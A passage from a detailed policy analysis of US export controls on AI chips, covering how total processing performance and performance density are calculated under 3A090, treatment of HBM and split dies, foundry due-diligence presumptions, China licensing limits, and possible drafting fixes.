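| TPP of 4,000 on 1,628 mm² (two H100-sized dies) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3A090.b becomes uncontrolled |

In the last row, a datacentre package leaves 3A090.a and .b altogether because of circuits that its designer had to buy anyway.

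Excluding the base dies is the better reading. Counting them would make a processor less restricted when its maker fitted newer and faster memory, which is the opposite of what BIS wants. It would also make the result depend on the memory supplier. Micron has kept its HBM4 base die on its own memory process, presumably a planar one, so the same processor could be in 3A090.b with Micron's memory and outside it with Samsung's. An exporter who leaves the base dies out runs no risk, since a smaller area can only raise the density. An exporter who counts them is relying on the plain text of the definition against BIS's only published answer, and should ask BIS first.

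The answer may change because memory companies are planning custom base dies that take over circuits from the processor, such as memory controllers. A memory controller is arguably still a "control interface", but a block of arithmetic circuits is not.

### Memory that computes

Some memory already does arithmetic. In 2021, Samsung announced a version of HBM2 with small multiplying circuits next to the memory cells, which saves the energy of moving data to the processor. Each stack could do about 1.2 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 19. Eight stacks would add about 150 to a package's TPP, less than 1% of the MI325X's total.

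The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists "in-memory processors" among the ICs that 3A090 covers, so these circuits count toward TPP even if an exporter calls the die a memory die. Their area does not count, because Samsung's multipliers are on DRAM dies, which are not made on a non-planar logic process, and BIS also excludes HBM area. The memory would therefore raise TPP without adding to the area, which would increase the performance density of the whole package.

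The effect could be much larger if the stacks have FinFET base dies that do arithmetic. For example, a datacentre processor with a TPP of 2,300 on 720 square millimetres has a PD of just under 3.2 and is outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Adding eight stacks whose base dies have a TPP of 250 each raises the total TPP to 4,300. If the base dies' area does not count, the PD is 5.97 and the package is in 3A090.a. If it does count, at 120 square millimetres per die, the PD is 2.6 and the package is in 3A090.b.

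The case for counting the area is stronger here than for an ordinary base die. BIS excluded HBM because it is memory and not logic, but that reason doesn't fit base dies that together contribute nearly half of a package's arithmetic. Counting the performance of a non-planar logic die while ignoring its area would also be odd. However, BIS has not drawn this distinction, and the phrase "all this area" contains no exception for memory that computes.

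### The two limits for sales to China

Memory matters only after a chip has been classified, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides how to treat a licence application. Its January 2026 policy of case-by-case review for China and Macau sets limits of 21,000 on TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second on "total DRAM bandwidth", but does not use performance density.

Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined bandwidth between the chip and its DRAM, whether in the same package, like HBM, or on the circuit board, like graphics memory. It excludes bandwidth to DRAM that the chip reaches over an external link if the exporter has already counted that bandwidth in a separate figure, interconnect bandwidth. All DRAM bandwidth must be counted in one of the two figures. The exporter can't count HBM bandwidth in the interconnect figure, because that figure excludes connections within the package.

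A designer could still gain from the split, because the rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth. A chip with 6,000 gigabytes per second of HBM bandwidth could draw another 1,000 from memory elsewhere in the server and stay under the 6,500 threshold. The exporter must report the interconnect bandwidth, though, so the officials reviewing the application would see it.

| Package | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
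|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Half of an Nvidia B200 | about 18,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Whole Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 has about a quarter to spare on both limits. The MI325X has 8% to spare on bandwidth and almost nothing on TPP.

Half of a B200 means one of its two compute dies with the four memory stacks that serve it. Such a package would have more arithmetic throughput than an H200 but less memory bandwidth, and would easily meet both limits. Two of them would contain everything in a B200 except the fast link between the dies. The performance density measure in 3A090 was meant to prevent this substitution, but the January limits have no equivalent. Half of the newer B300 would still exceed the TPP limit, because the full chip has a TPP of 54,000 and half of that is 27,000.

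Other parts of the rule would make the half-B200 difficult to sell. In its summary, BIS says the policy is for chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule, so a new design for the Chinese market would not qualify. The detailed certifications do not repeat this requirement, but they cap shipments to China and Macau at half of US shipments. Nvidia therefore could not ship any there until it found American buyers for a chip with half the performance of one they can already get.

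### The other conditions, and later changes

The review policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for a chip sent to China directly from Taiwan, so a package assembled in Taiwan has to go to the United States first, where the independent laboratory tests a sample from each shipment.

Applicants must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders or use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. They have to rule out military users, describe the buyer's physical security, and show how the buyer screens customers who rent the chips remotely. If any of those customers are located or headquartered in China or certain other countries, BIS asks for their names. If an application meets all these requirements, BIS decides it on the merits and can still refuse it.

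The policy followed President Trump's announcement on December 8, 2025, that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and similar products under an arrangement that pays 25% to the United States, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). In a press statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

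The policy is in tension with 3A090.c. An H200 contains six stacks of HBM3E. A Chinese chipmaker seeking those six stacks alone faces a presumption of denial, while a Chinese datacentre seeking the whole H200 gets case-by-case review. The difference makes some sense, because the datacentre becomes Nvidia's customer and the chipmaker its competitor. Grunewald and Akula similarly argue that strong HBM controls support the strategy of selling H200s, because they limit how many rival chips Huawei can make. This reasoning depends on the stacks staying attached to the H200.

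Later changes have mostly concerned who gets and uses the chips. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, reported that BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026, that companies headquartered in China, or with a parent there, need a licence for advanced computing items even for delivery in another country. The January policy does not help those buyers, because BIS presumes it will deny licences to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. The datacentre limit in the November 2026 rule, as Morrison Foerster describes it, counts only TPP, not memory bandwidth.

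## Step five: classifying a die before it is packaged

3A090.a and .b do not cover a die shipped alone if it is below their thresholds, even if the buyer plans to combine it with others in a package that far exceeds them. The exporter classifies the item being shipped, and a loose die is an IC with its own TPP and area. This gap is narrower than it seems because many compute dies exceed the thresholds before packaging, and since January 2025 BIS has held foundries and OSATs responsible for the final package as well as the die.

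### Small, dense dies

One compute die from an MI300X has a TPP of about 2,600 and a PD of about 22.7, so, like an H100 die or half a B200, it is in 3A090.a even before packaging. A datacentre die stays outside both paragraphs only if its TPP is below 1,600, or below 2,400 with a PD under 3.2. (A TPP of up to 4,800 with a PD under 1.6 would also do, but that takes more silicon than one exposure can print.)

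For modern silicon, the limit that matters is 1,600. A die with the H100's performance density reaches it at about 82 square millimetres, a tenth of the H100's size, and a denser die reaches it at a smaller size.

| Silicon as dense as | PD | Area at a TPP of 1,600 (mm²) | Dies needed to match the original package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 19.4 | 82 | 10 |
| AMD MI300X compute die | 22.7 | 70 | 14 |
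| Nvidia B300 (assuming 800 mm² per die) | 34 | 47 | 34 |

If an H100's silicon were divided into ten equal dies, each would have a TPP of about 1,580 and fall outside 3A090. Two of these dies in one package would have a TPP of about 3,160 at the same performance density, which would put the package under 3A090.a.

Joining fourteen compute dies is plausible, since AMD already joins twelve logic dies in the MI300X. Each extra die needs circuits along its edges to exchange data with its neighbours, but smaller dies lose less silicon to defects.

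A designer could also keep a larger die and disable part of it. With 23 compute units enabled instead of 38, an MI300X compute die would have a TPP of about 1,580. Eight of them would still total about 12,700, four fifths of an H100's TPP. This works only if the designer permanently disables the other units before the die ships.

### Large, slow dies

Large dies with low TPP can stay under the density limit of 3.2. A die like the H20's, with a TPP of 2,368 and an area of 814 square millimetres, is outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b when it ships alone. A package with two of these dies falls under 3A090.b, and a package with three falls under 3A090.a, as in the earlier HGX H20 calculation.

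A die falls outside 3A090.a only if its performance is already low enough when it is exported. An H20 die, for example, is in 3A090.a until Nvidia disables most of its arithmetic circuits.

A buyer trying to evade the controls would get little computing power from H20-class dies. Three of them have a total area of about 2,440 square millimetres and provide less than half the TPP of an H100. Ten small, dense dies match the H100's TPP with a third of that area. They are also harder to notice, because many ordinary phone and laptop processors are about the same size.

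### Wafers and loose dies in the regulations

3A090 does not require an IC to have a package. In Note 1 to 3A090.a, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to an "integrated circuit die" that a foundry may later package, and it applies the note to chips that foundries ship. That would make little sense if a circuit became an IC only once it was packaged.

Under a note in the older entry 3A001.a, exporters must judge a wafer, finished or unfinished, against the limits of that entry once its function is determined. The note doesn't mention 3A090, but the same approach is the natural one for AI chips. A foundry prints a wafer from masks (the stencils for the circuit pattern) that belong to one design, so the wafer's function is usually settled long before it is finished. Stopping production a few steps early would not exempt it from the controls. A gate array's function can be settled late,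 because the foundry starts with a wafer of generic transistors and wires them for a particular customer in the last steps.

The dies on a wafer normally have no connections to each other, so the exporter checks the design of each die instead of treating the wafer as one IC. Cerebras's wafer-scale processor is an exception, because its circuits are wired together across the whole wafer. A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 790 dies of 82 square millimetres. At the H100's performance density, their combined TPP is about 1.25 million, as much as 79 H100s, but none of them fall under 3A090 if each die stays below 1,600. Adding up the TPP of the whole wafer would bring them under control, but it would do the same to nearly every wafer of phone processors.

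### The datacentre test without a product

Both paragraphs exclude ICs with a TPP below 4,800 that are not for datacentres. A finished card has a brochure and a target market, but a loose die may have neither. Nvidia uses the same die design, of about 295 square millimetres, in the L4, a datacentre card, and the RTX 4070, a gaming card, and nobody could tell on the wafer which card a die will go into. The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a PD of 6.6, so it is in 3A090.a. The RTX 4070 has similar numbers but is outside the entry because it is not for datacentres.

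A bare die probably remains controlled if its designer plans even one datacentre use for it. The exclusion applies only to items "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", and a die intended for both datacentres and other markets is still designed for datacentres. A design that goes only into gaming cards has a much better claim to the exclusion.

### What the exporter knows about the final package

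Suppose an exporter ships the four quarters of the imaginary chip, each with a TPP of 1,500, and knows that the buyer will join them into a package with a TPP of 6,000. That knowledge doesn't change the classification, because TPP is a total for one IC and the quarters are still four separate ICs.

Knowledge of a later violation can still make the sale of a die illegal. The EAR's General Prohibition Ten bars anyone from proceeding with a transaction if they know that a violation is about to occur, and "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. If an exporter sends dies to a packaging plant in South Korea knowing that the packages will go on to China without the required licence, the exporter also violates the EAR.

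Packaging in China is a harder case. The quarters may arrive lawfully, and the package that would have needed an export licence is first assembled there. BIS could argue that the package is still subject to the EAR because it was made with US technology, and that handing it to another company in China needs a licence, but this could be hard to enforce. Other rules may stop the dies earlier, since BIS also restricts sales to listed companies and requires licences for many less powerful chips if the exporter knows they are bound for a Chinese supercomputer.

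All of this depends on what the exporter knows, and a dishonest buyer will simply not tell the foundry what the dies are for.

### Red Flag 19

In October 2023, BIS gave foundries a warning sign that did not depend on the performance a customer claims. Under Red Flag 19, a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM probably needs a licence. The foundry has to look into the buyer, the use and the destination, but the flag itself is not a ban. If the foundry can't settle its doubts, it should ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

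By January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that this was not enough. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can meet the 3A090 thresholds. The L4, for example, meets them with about 36 billion transistors and no HBM. BIS also described how a customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors, then hire an OSAT to build it into a package that exceeds the thresholds. A foundry that doesn't do the packaging might never learn of this. Even a foundry that does may have a contract that forbids it to analyse the design file, and performance is hard to judge from that file anyway.

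According to the House Select Committee on China (2026), Huawei obtained millions of logic dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company called Sophgo.

BIS therefore turned to facts that the factories can check. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can work with the OSAT to determine how many transistors the package contains.

### The presumption in Note 1

Note 1 to 3A090.a applies when a foundry or OSAT exports a logic IC made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors. BIS presumes that such an IC is in 3A090.a and is for datacentres, whatever its own TPP. The presumption therefore covers both a die that makes up a quarter of the imaginary chip and a phone processor while the foundry is shipping them.

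The customer's word is not enough to overcome the presumption. Note 1 allows three routes:

- **Designer's attestation.** An approved or authorised designer provides a datasheet or other statement of TPP and PD showing that the IC is not in 3A090.a.
- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the die outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the final package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
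- **Packaging by an approved OSAT.** The OSAT packages the die and makes the same attestation.

BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Boeing and the payments company Block. The list of 24 approved packaging companies includes TSMC, Samsung and Amkor. A company can't join either list if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, because BIS thinks such a company could come under pressure to give foundries false information.

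An authorised designer's status is provisional. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that mostly share US export policies. It cannot have a location or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an arms embargo. It must also give the foundry details of its business and products. The foundry reports these details and the quantities sold to BIS every quarter, and checks for signs of a front company, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination.

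For packages without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. BIS left out 2028, so under a literal reading of the rule the limit drops back to 30 billion for that year, though BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to last until 2029.

The February 2025 text has a worse error in paragraph d of the note. It tells foundries to presume that a chip is in 3A090.a if its package will have *fewer* than 30 billion transistors, the reverse of what the three routes require. BIS clearly meant 30 billion or more, so no foundry could sensibly rely on that sentence to ship a larger chip.

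### Counting the transistors

BIS asks for an "approximated transistor count", which for a die is its area multiplied by the number of transistors that its process can fit into a square millimetre. The count for the package is the sum of the counts for its advanced logic dies.

Take the quarters of the imaginary chip again, at 200 square millimetres each, on a process that fits an illustrative 100 million transistors into a square millimetre:

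200 × 100 million = 20 billion per die,

4 × 20 billion = 80 billion for the package.

The die alone has well under 30 billion transistors, but the final package has far more than 30 billion, so neither packaging route is available and the presumption stands. This is how Note 1 covers a die that is below the TPP threshold when it ships alone.

Multiplying a die's area by the maximum transistor density of its process usually overestimates the transistor count, because real designs don't pack transistors as tightly as the process allows. An H100 comes out at about 114 billion transistors if its process can fit 140 million per square millimetre, while Nvidia puts the actual number at 80 billion. BIS accepts the overestimate as a safe first check. For close cases, a foundry or OSAT may instead use standard design software to estimate the number from the layout file, including inactive transistors,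 though a contract may forbid it to analyse that file.

A package of four unlike dies shows which silicon goes into the sum. The densities are again illustrative.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Million transistors per mm² | Transistors counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die, 5 nm FinFET | 70 | 140 | 9.8 billion |
| Compute die, 5 nm FinFET | 70 | 140 | 9.8 billion |
| I/O die, 12 nm FinFET | 150 | 30 | 4.5 billion |
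| Analog die, 28 nm planar | 100 | Not needed | 0 |
| Total | | | 24.1 billion |

The planar die isn't counted because the presumption covers only advanced logic. The DRAM dies in an HBM stack aren't counted either, because they are memory.

It is less certain whether the FinFET base dies under HBM4 count toward the transistor allowance. At 120 square millimetres and 30 million transistors per square millimetre, each would have 3.6 billion transistors, and eight would use up nearly the whole allowance. BIS's advice to leave HBM out applies to the area in the PD calculation, not to the transistor count. Leaving base dies out of the area is cautious because it can only raise a chip's PD, but leaving them out of the transistor count makes it easier for the chip to pass, so the cautious choice here is to include them.

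### Whether the licence requirement lapsed

The presumption decides how a foundry has to classify a chip, but it doesn't by itself require a licence. BIS relied for that on the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which left foundries unsure whether a die presumed to be in 3A090.a still needed a licence everywhere.

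On June 19, 2026, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wrote on X about a foundry safeguard that had lapsed. Press reports cited him that month, and Senator Elizabeth Warren cites the post in a letter to BIS that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) released in July. Warren argues that BIS had inadvertently removed the requirement that made the foundry rule work. She also points out that BIS first uploaded its June 17 guidance under a filename beginning "fdd-faqs", apparently for "foundry due diligence", although the guidance did not mention the foundry problem. BIS later renamed the file.

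John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, took a milder view in a letter of August 6. He called the position ambiguous and said that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect. The rule's legal basis had become doubtful, but neither letter shows that foundries had stopped complying.

BIS's February 2025 correction supports both sides. It gave chips covered by Note 1 their own compliance date, January 31, 2025, which suggests that the foundry requirement could stand by itself. But it located the worldwide requirement in the paragraph of the EAR that the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten.

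BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026, on Chinese-headquartered companies abroad could not settle this. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026) explains that the licence requirement confirmed by the guidance dates from 2023, so it did not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule. The requirement also helps only if the foundry recognises the customer as Chinese, which a front company is meant to prevent.

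### The position in December 2026

The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the presumption but formally rescinded the worldwide licence requirement. Moolenaar had suggested replacing it with a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and OSATs, but neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of changes includes one. The presumption therefore seems to matter mainly for shipments to destinations where 3A090.a items need a licence and for customers with a Chinese parent. A foundry could classify a die as 3A090.a and still ship it without a licence to an unapproved designer in a country with no such requirement, if it believed the designer was independent.

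BIS also closed the two packaging routes for overcoming the presumption to any designer that is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or one of the five countries that BIS added in November. BIS restricts countries in these D groups over national security, missile technology or an arms embargo. Smaller designers without approved status had mainly used the packaging routes, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean trade paper ETNews.

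| Designer | Ways to overcome the presumption |
|---|---|
| Approved or authorised | Designer's attestation |
| Neither, with no location or parent in a listed country | Packaging by the foundry or an approved OSAT, below the transistor limit |
| Neither, with a location or parent in a listed country | None |

The change is reportedly meant to stop Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia from splitting designs to stay below the transistor limit, but it also affects honest start-ups. A designer headquartered in Singapore can't become authorised, because Singapore is in neither of the eligible country groups. Either BIS has to approve the designer first, or the foundry has to apply for a licence wherever one is required.

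Authorised status will become harder to keep after December 31, 2026, a deadline that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended from April 13. Until then, a designer qualifies by meeting the location test and agreeing to the reports. Afterwards, it must also have applied for approval, and its status ends 180 days after it applies. Read literally, this rule leaves designers that apply early worse off. One that applied in June 2026 would have used up its 180 days before the new year, while one that applies on December 31 would keep its status until June 29, 2027. BIS seems not to have intended this, since its summary says applicants may have authorised status for 180 days *after* the deadline.

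A die that is in 3A090.a can still go to a packaging plant without a licence. License Exception Advanced Computing Manufacturing (ACM) allows shipments to private companies that will develop, produce or store such chips, as long as neither the company nor its parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The January 2025 version also requires 3A090.a chips to have an approved or authorised designer. AMD could therefore send MI300X compute dies to an eligible plant in Malaysia, but a designer that is neither approved nor authorised could not use the exception for the same dies. BIS kept the exception in November, according to Morrison Foerster.

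### What the presumption misses

The 30 billion transistor limit could miss the four-die package in the transistor table. If its compute dies are as dense as those of an MI300X, each has a TPP of about 1,590 and is outside 3A090 on its own. Together they have a TPP of about 3,180. The non-planar area is 290 square millimetres, so the PD is about 11, and a datacentre package with those numbers is in 3A090.a. Yet the package has only 24.1 billion transistors, so the foundry or OSAT can truthfully attest that it is below the limit. The attestation doesn't change the package's classification, so anyone who knows its TPP still needs whatever licence applies.

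The limit keeps such packages fairly small. At the same densities, 30 billion transistors fit on about 214 square millimetres, which would give a TPP of about 4,900 if all of that area did arithmetic, less than a quarter of the MI300X's TPP. The maximum TPP is higher if the foundry counts transistors from the layout file, and it rises as designers get more arithmetic out of each transistor. The H100 has a TPP of about 200 per billion transistors and the B300 about 260, so 30 billion transistors would give a TPP of about 5,900 at the H100's ratio and 7,800 at the B300's.

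More chips pass under the higher transistor limits for packages without HBM. The L4, for example, has about 36 billion transistors and uses ordinary graphics memory. It is in 3A090.a today, but it would pass in 2029 if an unapproved designer outside the listed countries had designed it.

The presumption doesn't cover planar chips above the 16/14 nm node, no matter how many a buyer combines. It also doesn't test whether slow dies add up to a package in 3A090.b. AMD's MI210 has HBM and about 29 billion transistors, so it could pass a check based on a transistor count from the layout file, even though its TPP and PD put it in 3A090.b.

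The presumption also applies only to foundries and OSATs. Once a designer or distributor has the loose dies, it classifies them by their actual TPP and PD, so a die with a TPP below 1,600 is again outside 3A090. A similar gap can arise when a foundry packages each die separately. Some packages are barely larger than the die, and another company could later mount several of them on a shared substrate, even though the foundry had attested to what it believed was the final package.

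Approved and authorised designers have the easiest route, because they attest to the TPP and PD of "the IC", not the final package. A designer could truthfully say that a die with a TPP of 1,500 is not in 3A090.a while planning to combine four of them in one package. BIS is relying on its vetting of the designer, which is reasonable for a company like AMD but less reassuring for an authorised designer that BIS has not yet approved.

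## Which choices of wording close or open the gap

A die with a TPP of 1,500 is outside 3A090 because of several separate drafting decisions, any of which BIS could change. Most changes would also bring in goods that nobody meant to control, especially server processors, the general-purpose chips that run websites and databases. Each change would work only if someone could check the facts it depended on.

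### Server processors already over the thresholds

CSET reviewed more than 900 AI chip products and found that a few general-purpose processors had already reached the thresholds. Tesla's D1 and three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy appeared to need a full licence for China. Another 13, all Intel Xeon datacentre processors, appeared to qualify for Notified Advanced Computing, the exception for datacentre chips in 3A090.b.

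BIS probably did not intend 3A090 to cover general-purpose processors. CSET points out that they are missing from the types of chip listed under that entry, although BIS did list them under 3A991.p, the entry for less sensitive chips. But the 3A090 list only gives examples, so a processor that meets the entry's thresholds is covered.

The cause is that designers have added matrix-multiplication circuits to server processors. They did so because sending data to a separate accelerator takes time, which matters when a user is waiting for a chatbot to answer. Alibaba Cloud advertises Xeons as an alternative to accelerators for running AI models.

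Makers of server processors seldom publish operations per second, so CSET calculates them from the number of cores, the operations each core does per clock cycle, and the clock speed. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, each of which can do 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. With every core busy, the clock runs at up to 2.9 billion cycles per second:

64 × 2,048 × 2.9 billion ≈ 380 trillion operations per second,

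380 × 8 ≈ 3,040 TPP.

The processor's two FinFET dies have a combined area of about 1,526 square millimetres. At the faster clock, its performance density (PD) is therefore 2.0, and it falls under 3A090.b. At the base clock of 1.9 billion cycles per second, its total processing performance (TPP) would be about 1,990 and its PD 1.3, which is outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b. CSET uses the faster clock where it is available, which fits BIS's instruction to take the theoretical maximum, and asks BIS for guidance on which clock to use.

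CSET expected more processors to cross the thresholds, and they have. Intel's Xeon 6980P, released in 2024, has 128 cores and runs at up to 3.2 billion cycles per second. Its TPP, calculated by the same method, is about 6,700, which is high enough to meet the threshold in 3A090.a.

This is good evidence that the thresholds are starting to cover ordinary processors, but 17 products out of more than 900 is a small share, and some of them were made for AI. Tesla, for example, designed the D1 to train neural networks. CSET also notes that a processor that can run AI models frees other chips in China for training. On the other hand, Intel as a whole earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China, and Chinese buyers who fear losing access may turn to local designers such as Loongson. CSET expects American companies to respond by disabling the matrix circuits in versions for China. Intel did something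 similar with its 2021 desktop processors when it switched off a set of vector instructions, first through microcode and later with fuses.

### The unit: die, package or board

If every die were measured separately, Intel's 8592+ would no longer fall under 3A090, because each of its dies has a TPP of about 1,520. The same would be true of any accelerator assembled from small enough dies, so the gap would extend from loose dies to finished packages. For example, the four quarters of the imaginary chip would stay outside the entry even after a packaging company had joined them into a product with a TPP of 6,000.

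The present rule avoids that gap by adding up the performance of the dies in a package. Its weakness is that a die can cross a border before it is packaged.

Adding up whole boards would do nothing about that weakness, since boards come even later. It would cover the HGX H20, which the present text, on the better reading, does not cover. It would also move a standard server board with two Xeon 8592+ processors, which have a combined TPP of about 6,080, from the lower tier to the higher one. A customs officer could easily check a server by opening it and counting the processors. The rule would also be fairly easy to avoid. Nvidia already sells a system that links 72 processors in 18 separate trays by cable, so a designer could put fewer processors on each board without giving up fast links.

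### Lowering the floor

The simplest way to bring small dies under the controls is to lower the minimum TPP of 1,600. A designer could still get around a lower minimum by splitting the silicon into smaller dies, but the package would be harder to build. The table shows how many dies it would take to match an H100 at the H100's density. The last column assumes, for illustration, that each die has a 99.5% chance of being attached without a fault.

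| TPP floor | Largest die outside control (mm²) | Dies to match an H100 | Packages without an assembly fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 82 | 10 | 95% |
| 800 | 41 | 20 | 90% |
| 400 | 21 | 40 | 82% |
| 200 | 10 | 80 | 67% |

Losing a third of the packages is expensive, but probably not enough to deter a government-backed buyer with no other source of chips. Using more dies also means using more silicon for the circuits that connect them.

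BIS would have to lower the TPP floor in both 3A090.a and 3A090.b. If it lowered only the floor in 3A090.a, a designer could stay outside both paragraphs by spreading a TPP of 1,500 over 260 square millimetres, for a PD of 5.8.

The ordinary goods affected would be small datacentre cards. A floor of 800 would bring Nvidia's L2 under 3A090.b. Gaming chips would stay out because the Bureau of Industry and Security excluded products not meant for datacentres, so that the thresholds would not cover more and more such products over time. A foundry would be no better able than it is now to check the TPP a customer reports.

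### Judging a die by its destination

BIS could instead classify a die by the package it is meant for. It could use the EAR's existing concept of "specially designed", which covers certain parts made for controlled products but excludes those that meet listed conditions. Under such a rule, a die that makes up a quarter of the imaginary chip would fall under 3A090.a because the finished package has a TPP of 6,000.

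This matches the purpose of the control better than a lower floor does, and it would not cover unrelated small chips. It could still cover too much. The I/O dies of an MI300X do no arithmetic that counts toward TPP, but they are designed for a controlled package. BIS would have to decide whether to control them. If it chose not to, it could limit the rule to dies that add to the package's TPP.

A bigger problem is that the rule would depend on the designer telling the truth. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), a trade group, complained that foundries and packaging companies can't calculate the TPP of dies from unapproved designers, because they aren't allowed to rely on those designers' specifications. These companies would know even less about a package that another company was going to assemble.

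BIS would also need to avoid counting the same performance several times. If a licence application listed each quarter with the package's full TPP, four quarters would total 24,000 instead of 6,000. In the association's example of a related problem under the AI Diffusion Rule, 0.9 million TPP becomes 2.7 million because the rule counts the wafers, dies and finished products again in each country they pass through. BIS could use the package's TPP for classification and the die's own TPP for totals.

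### Counting only the dies that compute

A designer can lower a package's PD by adding non-planar logic that does no arithmetic. BIS could prevent this by counting only the area of compute dies. The earlier example, with a TPP of 4,000 on 400 square millimetres, would then keep its PD of 10 however much of this logic the designer added on other dies. The change would not affect a die below the TPP floor, or an H20, whose idle circuits are on the compute die.

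Loose wording would let a designer put one small multiplier on each padding die and call it a compute die. Counting only dies with a minimum TPP per square millimetre would prevent this. If the minimum were 1, an H20 die, at 2.9, would count, but a 400-square-millimetre padding die with a TPP of 10 would not.

A rule that counted only the area of compute dies would penalize designs with a good reason for extra silicon, such as an accelerator with a large separate cache. It would also raise the PD of server processors that keep their I/O circuits on separate dies. Verification would be harder because an inspector would need evidence of what each die does, from the designer or from a teardown, in addition to the die outlines and process type needed now.

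### The link test of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's original 3A090.a covered a chip only if it had both a processing score of 4,800 and a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other ICs. The exporter added up transfers in both directions across all inputs and outputs, except those to and from volatile memory, which includes HBM. A chip also met the transfer rate condition if it could be programmed to reach that rate.

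The idea was that training a large model requires many chips to exchange data, so a chip with slow connections is less useful for it. The condition was also easy to design around. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 by slowing the links between processors, as the Congressional Research Service describes. The Chinese designer Biren removed one of the eight external links from its BR100, according to SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*. Adding the connection to the host computer gives these totals, in gigabytes per second:

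| Chip | Links between processors | Link to host | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 600 | 64 | 664 |
| Nvidia A800 | 400 | 64 | 464 |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM version) | 900 | 128 | 1,028 |
| Nvidia H800 | 400 | 128 | 528 |
| Biren BR100, original | 512 | 128 | 640 |
| Biren BR100, revised | 448 | 128 | 576 |

The BR100 was a harder case than the Nvidia chips because it has two compute dies, which exchange data at 896 gigabytes per second. ServeTheHome put that at more than twice the speed of the corresponding link in AMD's MI250X. If the package is the IC, this link is internal and the revised BR100 has a rate of 576. If each die is an IC, the link connects it to another IC, and one die has

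896 + 256 + 128 = 1,280 gigabytes per second.

Each die can do about 1,024 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a processing score of about 8,200, so it also meets the other condition. An unpackaged BR100 die could therefore be controlled while a finished package with two of them was not. This is the reverse of the present gap, in which the package can be controlled when its dies are not.

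SemiAnalysis noted that BIS had not said whether to measure the die or the package. It also worried about the BR104, a slower product that has one of the BR100's dies, with the link to a second die switched off. It argued that a Chinese packaging company could take BR104s apart and rebuild the dies into BR100s with equipment from before 2010. SemiAnalysis was wrong that BIS had given no guidance on wafers, because the October 2022 rule extended the older note on wafers to every entry in the group that includes 3A090.

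After reports that TSMC and Biren had judged both chips to be below the limit, the uncertainty led TSMC to stop making them while it checked, according to eeNews Analog's *TSMC stops work on Chinese AI chip amid sanctions consfusion*. A year later, BIS put Biren on the Entity List, its list of companies that need a licence for most US technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link condition in October 2023, as its press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* confirms. BIS cited public comments, recent technology and the first rule's effect on national security as its reasons. In the new rule, it said it had learned that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training as the controlled ones. Without the link condition, the A800 and H800 fell under 3A090.a on their TPP alone, which was about 5,000 and 15,800 respectively.

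Later experience supports that decision. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks for moving data. The slower links reduced performance somewhat but did not prevent the training.

Bringing back the 2022 test would not help with small dies, because it required a score of 4,800 as well as fast links. A die with a TPP of 1,500 would still fall outside it. BIS could instead use link speed to identify dies that are meant to be joined, and lower the TPP floor only for those with very fast connections to other dies in the same package. Most small datacentre cards have a single logic die, so they would be unaffected. Packaging engineers could help check for these connections, which normally need dense rows of contacts that are visible on the die.

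Some consumer chips have these links too. Apple's M1 Max laptop processor has one that runs at 2,500 gigabytes per second when it joins two dies, although laptops with a single die don't use it. The test would also have to exclude ordinary connections to the rest of the computer, such as the Xeon 8592+'s 80 lanes for expansion cards, which alone can carry about 630 gigabytes per second.

### Memory bandwidth and the H20

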